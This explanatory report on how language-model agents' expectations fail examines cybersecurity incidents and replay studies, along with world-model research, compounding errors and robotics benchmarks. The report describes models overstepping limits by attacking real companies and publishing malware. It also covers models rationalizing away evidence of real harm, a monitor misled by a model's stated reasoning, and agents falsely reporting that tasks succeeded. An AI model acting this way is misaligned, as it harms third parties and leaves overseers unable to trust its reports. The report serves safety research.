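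Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model couldn't reach its intended target and broke into another organization's systems instead. It later recognized that the systems were real and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to get into a real security company's systems.

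Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognize the certificate authorities (organizations that vouch for the identity of websites), though they were genuine. It also took the 2026 date on the systems as proof of staging, but Mythos 5 was released in 2026, so every real computer it could reach would show that year or later. When automated security scanners began installing the software, the model took them for a scripted part of the exercise.

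Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had a false belief about their environment. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. There was a reasonable case for this, since the prompts were wrong about the internet. Security exercises also often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that something has gone wrong.

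### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In September, Anthropic revised this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The problems it now saw were biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

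The belief a model states may differ from its operative belief, the one that guides its actions. Mythos 5 may have had a false expectation, taking the internet for a simulation and acting accordingly. It may have been rationalizing, which means concluding that the targets were fake because this allowed it to finish the task. Or it may have been indifferent, so that whether the targets were real made little difference to what it did. Stronger signs of reality should have different effects in each case:

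| Explanation | What the model writes | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| False expectation | More often that the targets are real | Stops more often |
| Rationalization | New reasons why the targets are fake | Carries on while it can find such reasons |
| Indifference | More often that the targets are real, or nothing on the subject | Carries on |

Anthropic tested this by replaying Mythos 5's run from just before the model committed to publishing the software, with changes to the evidence it saw. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. In one replay it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

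A false expectation does not explain this result, because what the model wrote changed while what it did stayed the same. But Mythos 5 did take account of whether the target was real when the evidence was unambiguous, and only then. After Anthropic added a line stating outright that the computer was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

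A careful agent would stop much sooner. Suppose that completing the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real organization costs 99. If p is the probability that the target is real, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p

This is negative whenever p is above 1%. At one point in the replays, Mythos 5 put the probability at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence. Anthropic asked the same question whenever the model admitted some chance of real harm. In 56% of these cases it asserted that its environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Lowering the estimate in response to a question about its behaviour looks more like rationalization than weighing evidence.

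Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without its context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, from about 1% of the results. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a model told that it is in a simulation should need stronger evidence than one that has not been told this.

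The model's answers changed over time, which the prompt cannot so easily explain. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software, about 1,150 actions later. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated throughout.

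The model's long record of treating the internet as fake may have made it more likely to continue, because a language model predicts from its own earlier output. In replays, a reminder of which systems belonged to the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between.

Anthropic looked for unstated doubts using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output described something as real. But the output can include made-up details, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

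### Different errors in the other two models

When Anthropic paused Opus 4.7's attack and asked, the model identified its target as real 89% of the time, but it also answered that it was authorized to access the company's system 75% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was years old barely changed how often the model went on to access the system (69% without the record, 67% with it). A notice on the system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining access involved only reading. A firmer instruction in the prompt lowered the rate to zero.

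Opus 4.7's behaviour therefore depended on a false expectation that it had permission, which it questioned in only 1.5% of replays. When asked who had authorized it to attack a real company, it always answered that nobody had.

The research model investigated more carefully whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It had interpreted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy of the model, shown each piece without context, interpreted 66% that way.

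The model's stated belief affected its actions. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model had recognized a real company and stopped, this time starting its reasoning with a sentence about whether the environment was real. The model backed off in every replay when the sentence said the environment was real, and in none when it said the environment was simulated. So a model can reach a false belief through biased reasoning and then act on it. Without an added sentence, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the good outcome in the original run may have been lucky.

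Pressure to complete the task probably contributed to the bias. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model always ended the task within four turns of losing its original target.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. The model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

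Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. When the record of a long task no longer fits in a model's input, software summarizes it. To investigate, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI took one of these summaries from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about its situation.

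With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore had a much larger effect than the information about who would be harmed.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the model. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic's line appeared in the result the model had just received, while AISI's additions were in a summary, with many turns to follow. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that information affects the model less after even a few turns. But the two incidents also involved different targets and plans, and nobody has tested position alone.

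The summaries can preserve a mistake. The original summaries described real people and systems with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the model's assumption carried over into the next part of the work. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with more neutral ones in all their experiments, but the attacks continued.

Other models also acted against their stated judgement. In one comparison, six of the seven models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

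### Bad arguments that all point the same way

An indifferent model would have no need to argue that its target was fake, although acting against a correct judgement looks like indifference. When AISI asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave arguments that did not support its conclusion. In 90% of answers, it cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which is common among real programmers. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date. Some arguments were circular. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must control the maintainer's account.

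The clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete a task. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

The one-sided errors do not prove that the model was rationalizing, because a model that sincerely expected a simulation might also accept weak arguments for one. A better test would keep the evidence the same and change what the model gains from its conclusion. OpenAI's experiment with the two deployment rules was similar, and the model's reasoning depended on the incentive. But that experiment used a different model and concerned tests of ability, so it supports AISI's explanation only indirectly.

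The evidence on Mythos 5 best fits a mixture of rationalization and partial indifference. The model could recognize signs that a situation was real, but it usually explained them away. When it did acknowledge them, it often continued unless the evidence or an instruction was unmistakable. A false expectation may have started this, since the prompt in Anthropic's test had told the model there was no internet access.

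### Testing for this in simulations

Researchers cannot safely repeat these incidents on the real internet, so they study them in simulations, where a model that describes its environment as fake is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%. But in 89% of its runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real system.

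Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises has the same limitation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model correctly says it is in one, because models have said the same about real systems.

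A model's stated belief can also mislead the systems that monitor it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record.

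## Why a good predictor can fail when it acts

A language model's predictions don't change a document that someone else has written, but an agent's actions change what it sees next. One unusual action can put the agent in a situation that its training text never described.

Zhu points out that predicting text can teach a model both a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) and the consequences of actions. To continue "The door was locked, so she", a model has to predict what a person would do, and to continue "She pushed the door and it", it has to predict what would happen.

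### A model that learned the board

The best-known evidence that predicting sequences can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, such as C5, and did not include the board or the rules.

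Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not just memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained classifiers to predict from the model's internal state whether each square was empty, black or white. The best were right 98.3% of the time, compared with about 74% for classifiers trained on a network with random weights. Changing the internal state to represent a slightly different board could change the moves the model predicted, so the model was using this information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a simpler description of the board, in which the model records each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. *Revisiting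 the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game.

### A route planner with an impossible map

A model can also predict almost perfectly even when its internal map is inaccurate. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for the shortest routes between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides. Nearly all the turns it predicted were possible on the real streets. When given new pairs of start and end points, it produced the shortest route 97% of the time.

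They then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached, and the model continued from there. They repeated the test with a model trained on random walks through the city. The table shows how often each model still produced a valid route.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
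|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The variety of the random walks probably helped the model trained on them more than their quantity did, because shortest routes never show how to get back from a wrong turn. That model was larger than the first and had about 30 times as many routes to learn from. The researchers also trained a third model, just as large, on 31 million routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths. It had more than ten times as many routes as the first model, yet it produced valid routes only 52% of the time with 1% detours.

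Even the model trained on random walks did not have a correct map. The map researchers drew from its routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate gave a much better map, so random mistakes alone do not explain the model's faulty one.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect 4 to explain why legal moves are weak evidence of a good map. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A harder test uses two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. On this test, the model trained on shortest routes scored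 10% and the one trained on random walks scored 50%.

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on random games and another on championship games. On the same test, the random-game version did well and the championship version did poorly. When Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves, the championship version failed immediately, while the random-game version played almost perfectly. The championship version had far fewer games to train on, which may explain part of the difference.

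Some of the taxi models' errors may have come from poor planning instead of a bad map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with test routes that needed no more planning than the training routes. Networks with more layers did substantially better, so the failure depends partly on the network's design.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

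In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why with a law of gravity that applies to everything with mass. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of where planets would go next explained more than 99.99% of the variation in their positions.

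The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should need few examples, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but this model's predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers based the predictions on the true masses and positions instead, the same search found Newton's law every time.

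*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to how the model received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues simplified the task and gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. A model that could see the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account of orbits, while one that could see only the last two represented the force almost perfectly, as in Newton's.

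The model that had learned ellipses predicted orbits better than the one that had learned forces, so training for accurate prediction did not push it toward learning about forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the model with forces would work in situations unlike its training data, though they did not test this. An ellipse does not help to predict where a planet would go if something knocked it off course, and an agent has to make that kind of prediction about its own actions.

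Vafa and colleagues also found that Othello models can keep only as much of the board as they need to identify legal moves. When a model trained on games learned to reconstruct the board, its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Still, what these models keep can help them learn to tell which player has more discs. After some extra training, a model first trained on games got this right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

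Evidence from general-purpose models is more limited. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the values to predict were forces, and tested only five solar systems, so the result does not show that the models could not apply Newton's law when asked to.

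### How small mistakes add up

Training a model to copy an expert's recorded actions is called *behaviour cloning*, and training a language model on text is one form of it. Its main weakness is that the recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. A model that copies a good driver is trained on very few examples of a car drifting off the road.

Suppose that a task has T steps and that, in the situations an expert would meet, the model makes a mistake with probability e at each step. Each step that goes wrong costs 1. If the model always recovers immediately, the expected cost is at most eT. If it never recovers, a mistake at the first step costs T, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is then at most

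e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of T, and researchers usually give the bound as eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, eT is 0.1 and eT² is 10, while the sum above gives about 5. Roughly 90% of runs would contain no mistakes, but the rest would lose about half their steps on average. A model could therefore match an expert's recorded choices 99.9% of the time and still fail badly in one run out of ten.

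This argument goes back to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell, who gave an example with three states where the total error grows this quickly. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when their model predicted each position in an orbit from its own earlier predictions. Small errors grew until the planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random errors to the past positions during training made the predictions much more stable, because the model learned to predict from positions that were slightly wrong.

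### When the cost grows more slowly

The formula starts from the error rate at a single step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead consider the probability of making any mistake in a whole run. They prove that, under certain conditions, this probability has an upper limit that depends on the number of recordings but not on their length.

If that probability is q, a run loses at most qT steps on average, since it can't lose more than all T of its steps. If q is 10%, that limit is 10 steps for a task of 100 steps and 100 steps for a task of 1,000, a tenth of the steps in both cases. With e fixed at 0.001, eT² would rise from 10 to 1,000, or every step in the longer task.

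The proof has four conditions. Language models meet the first two, because they train with the logarithmic loss and use the same weights at every step. The other two are that the expert always chooses the same action in the same situation, and that the model is capable of copying the expert exactly. Internet text meets neither of these very well. Different people continue the same sentence in different ways, and when the expert varies, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

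Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when a model can't copy its target exactly, next-token training can produce a model whose error grows with the length of the sequence, even if much better weights exist for the same network. Changing the loss at each token cannot completely remove this growth. The theory therefore does not settle how quickly errors build up in real language models. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the drop in performance did not grow with length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, and the results for generating text were similar but less clear.

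### Knowing the steps and failing to carry them out

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors build up in language models on a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt listed common words, each with a number. At every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

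If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps correctly with probability p^t. This probability falls below half after about 69 steps when p = 0.99, and after about 693 steps when p = 0.999. A small improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore make a model useful for much longer tasks.

The models did worse than this formula predicts. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes after 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The models lost some accuracy even when the record had no wrong answers, so the length of the input also contributed.

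A model trained to continue text could be expected to make more mistakes after seeing its own, because a document with many wrong sums is likely to contain more. Larger models could carry out more steps, but their earlier mistakes affected them at least as much as smaller models. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn and Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not carry out four.

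The prompt contained both the plan and the numbers, though someone who saw only the wrong totals might conclude that the models could not add or did not understand the task. The model that walked into walls in the text maze had a similar problem, and reasoning helped there too.

It is less clear how much reinforcement learning (RL) teaches models to recover from mistakes. Developers usually train reasoning models with RL, which lets a model practise in situations its own errors create. But Sinha and colleagues compared answering with and without reasoning, so their results can't separate the effect of RL from the effect of more reasoning tokens. In the text games with locked chests, RL did poorly at teaching a recovery that almost never appeared in the training games, which suggests that RL has limits.

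### Taking a guess as evidence

A model can also go wrong by learning from its own actions as if someone better informed had chosen them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *self-delusion* and explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out what the expert was told.

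Let h be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. Each box is equally likely to have the prize. If the model watches the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(h = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

This is correct, because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, because the expert in the recordings opened each box half the time. If it picks box 1 and applies the same formula to its own choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one.

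The mistake is to treat an action the model chose as if it were an action it had observed. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's did not. Researchers write do(a) for an *intervention*, an action set from outside that does not depend on its usual causes. Opening a box at random reveals nothing about the prize until someone looks inside, so

P(h | do(a)) = P(h) = ½

The model should therefore still expect a frog half the time. It can learn from what it finds in the box, but its choice of box is not evidence of what is inside.

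Self-delusion can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert may treat its own choices as evidence of which machine is best. If it does, then each time it chooses a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The odds therefore double each time the model tries a machine and loses.

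In one of three simulated runs, such a model chose the same bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. In another, it happened to settle on the best machine. Models that treated their choices as interventions tried more machines at first and mostly chose the best one by the end of each run.

Clearer results would have solved the problem. If the best machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, each loss would divide the odds by 19, which more than cancels the factor of 6. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect self-delusion to matter little when a model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would still lack the expert's hidden information. Foster and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the model can see whatever the expert's choice depends on.

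Writers often know things they don't put in the text. A programmer who writes "All the tests pass" has usually run the tests, so in training text the sentence is good evidence that they passed. If a model writes that sentence as a guess, then predicts what follows as if a programmer had written it, the model will expect the code to work. Ortega and colleagues add that training a new model on such text would confirm the error. Current chat systems mark which parts of a conversation the model wrote, and reinforcement learning scores the model on the results of its own actions, so newer models may learn to give their own guesses less weight.

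### Agents that assume an action worked

Agents often report success when they have failed. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents using computer-aided design software claimed to have finished in 153 of 156 attempts, and 64.1% of those claims were correct. Since the agents almost always claimed success, a user could learn very little from the claim about whether the work was right.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and introduced tool faults in 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of runs ended with the right answer, and 6% to 26% ended with a wrong answer stated as fact.

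The type of fault mattered more than the choice of agent. Agents tended to admit failure when a tool refused a request outright, but they gave a confident wrong answer in up to 38% of runs when it returned only part of the data. They typically accepted the faulty data the first time they saw it, without trying again or mentioning a problem, and based the rest of their work on it. Preventing them from reasoning first raised the rate of confident wrong answers by 8.3 percentage points.

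Both studies measured how runs ended, so they can't show how much of this was self-delusion. When an agent trusts an incomplete file, the error comes from its tool rather than its own guess. An agent that claims to have finished may have learned in post-training that people reward such claims. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an agent the same statement, such as "the file has been saved", once as its own earlier remark and once as a message from the tool. An agent that correctly distinguishes the two should trust the tool's message much more.

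*Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls an action a *silent failure* when it takes effect on the wrong target without warning, so that later steps build on the error. If the system had refused the action, the agent could have tried something else.

An agent can also wrongly assume that an action failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that most agent systems treat a tool call as either a success or a failure, but a request that times out may already have taken effect. If an agent orders a part, gets no reply and orders it again, two parts may arrive. The missing reply is weak evidence that the first order failed, so the agent should check the list of orders before placing another.

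## What happens when text-trained models control robots

A robot with arms or legs needs new movement commands many times a second, and a large language model can take several seconds to produce one, so developers usually split the work between two models. The planner, a language model that also takes images, breaks a request such as "clear the table" into steps. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) then carries out each step by turning camera images and a short instruction into movements of the robot's joints and grippers.

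A VLA learns how to move from recordings of robots doing tasks correctly. This is a form of behaviour cloning, so it carries the same risk that small errors add up. But many VLAs start from a model already trained on text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), for example, describes a VLA built on Google's Gemma models. Expectations from text can therefore affect both parts of a robot's software.

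### Weighing what is sensible against what is possible

A language model may propose a step that makes sense in writing but that the robot can't carry out from where it is. SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues at Google published in 2022, was an early attempt to deal with this. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description, and SayCan gave every skill a score:

score = P(useful next step | request) × P(success | what the robot observes now)

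The first probability came from the language model and the second from a model trained to predict whether the robot would succeed at the skill.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "go to the counter" 0.3. If the sponge is out of reach, picking it up might have a 5% chance of success, and going to the counter 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives scores of 0.03 for picking up the sponge and 0.27 for going to the counter, so the robot goes to the counter. There, the chance of successfully picking up the sponge might rise to 80%, which would raise the score for that action to 0.48.

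SayCan used a separate estimate to correct for the language model's expectations without changing them. It made this estimate before the robot acted, and only for the listed skills. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* that SayCan chooses the next skill without determining whether the last one worked.

### An office robot that passes the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planners separately from VLAs by using a robot too simple to need a VLA. The robot was a small wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. Ready-made software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance, so the language model only had to choose actions such as driving a certain distance, going to a point on the map, taking a photo or messaging someone.

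In October 2025, the researchers reported results for six models, with five runs of each task. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the tasks or the building.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
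| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route as a series of short moves | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, at 40%, compared with 95% for people. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.1 was one run out of 30, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between models and people is too large to be due to chance. Opus 4.1 scored 60% at planning a long route, but some of the models' successes were partly luck. The researchers noticed that models picked points in a straight line to the target and ignored the walls, and that repeated failed attempts sometimes happened to move the robot around a corner.

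In the task that every model failed, the user had left the spot marked on the map. To pass, the robot had to notice this and ask where the user was or look elsewhere. The software sent the model camera images at the start and end of every movement, so the model had some evidence that nobody was there. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that the models lacked awareness of implicit social cues. The models may also have relied on the map more than the pictures, much as other models counted four legs on a five-legged dog, or they may not have examined the pictures for a person at all. Asking each model on arrival whether anyone was at the desk would help separate these explanations.

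Models also tended to leave too early. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and began docking six seconds later. To pass, a model had to use its waiting tool or mention that it would wait. This standard was fairly strict, and one of the three people seems to have failed too.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day contest in August 2025 between two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts. Each team had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and only one could use Claude. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

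Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of this bad advice and gave up on the easiest method until the organizers gave them a hint. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model at the time, could not do the tasks without human help and also got stuck on connecting to the robot.

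In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks the following June with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The table shows the total time for the four programming tasks that both human teams had completed.

| | Time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
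| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.7, average of three runs | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The tasks in the experiment included reading the robot's camera and laser sensor, writing a program to steer the robot, and tracking its path. Opus 4.7's results varied little between runs on most tasks, and it wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that used Claude.

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. The human teams had failed at this too, though people succeeded when they steered the robot by hand, because they could see the ball going off course and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably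 do it with more time and supporting software.

### Documented interfaces and physical feedback

Butter-Bench and the second Project Fetch experiment used different models, robots and tasks, so their results can't be compared directly. But Opus 4.7's uneven results within the Project Fetch experiment suggest that text teaches some parts of a robot task better than others. People write about connecting to sensors in manuals, forum posts and published code, but they have little reason to write down how hard they nudged a ball, or how they changed the next nudge when it rolled left.

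Software also makes it easy to find out whether something worked. A program that fails usually produces an error message, often with the line that caused the failure. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a robot that closes its gripper and gets no such message. Someone has to build a check for whether the robot is holding the cup, has missed it or has let it slip.

In their calculation, a robot that succeeds at each step of a five-step task with probability 0.8 completes the task with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a second model judges each step with 93% accuracy and the robot can try up to five times, that probability rises to 91%. This assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which would be too optimistic for a robot that keeps repeating the same bad grasp.

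The 93% figure came from a test on 90 moments from real robot tasks. All of the judge's errors were the harmful kind, in which it classified a failed or unfinished action as a success. Wang and colleagues compared their system, which checks and retries, with a planner based on SayCan on a real robot. Both used GPT-5.5 and the same tools. Their system did better, and its advantage grew as the tasks became longer and more complex.

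*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about interfaces, because it compares several ways for the same models to control the same robots. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as the best Claude models when they had to write a program to keep a simulated robot dog balanced. They did much worse than those Claude models when they had to set the motor forces themselves at every step. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor by either method.

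Slow responses didn't cause these failures, because the researchers paused the simulator while each model was working. On a real robot, speed would be a further problem. Balancing the dog takes about 83 commands a second, but models answering without reasoning produced only one every few seconds.

Performance also depended on the interface when models controlled a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. Models that chose every movement of the gripper completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. They did far better when a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But the VLA did even better on its own, because the models often overrode its correct proposals. Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the study, overrode the VLA too often and did worse here than two older Claude models.

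The planner was more useful on three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone. Several models completed some of these, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share. So a language model can help a VLA with an unfamiliar task, but it may do harm if it can't distinguish unfamiliar tasks from familiar ones.

### VLAs that repeat their training

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many models score above 90%. Two studies from 2025 suggest that these scores greatly overstate what the models can do.

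*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the tasks, including the camera position, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instruction. The table shows the results for two of the models it tested, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and for π0.5, a successor to π0. The π0.5 figures come from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

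| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Camera position | 56% | 14% | 72% |
| Starting position of the arm | 32% | 6% | 77% |
| Wording of the instruction | 80% | 59% | 87% |
| Lighting | 89% | 85% | 96% |
| Background | 93% | 81% | 95% |
| Layout of the objects | 74% | 69% | 86% |

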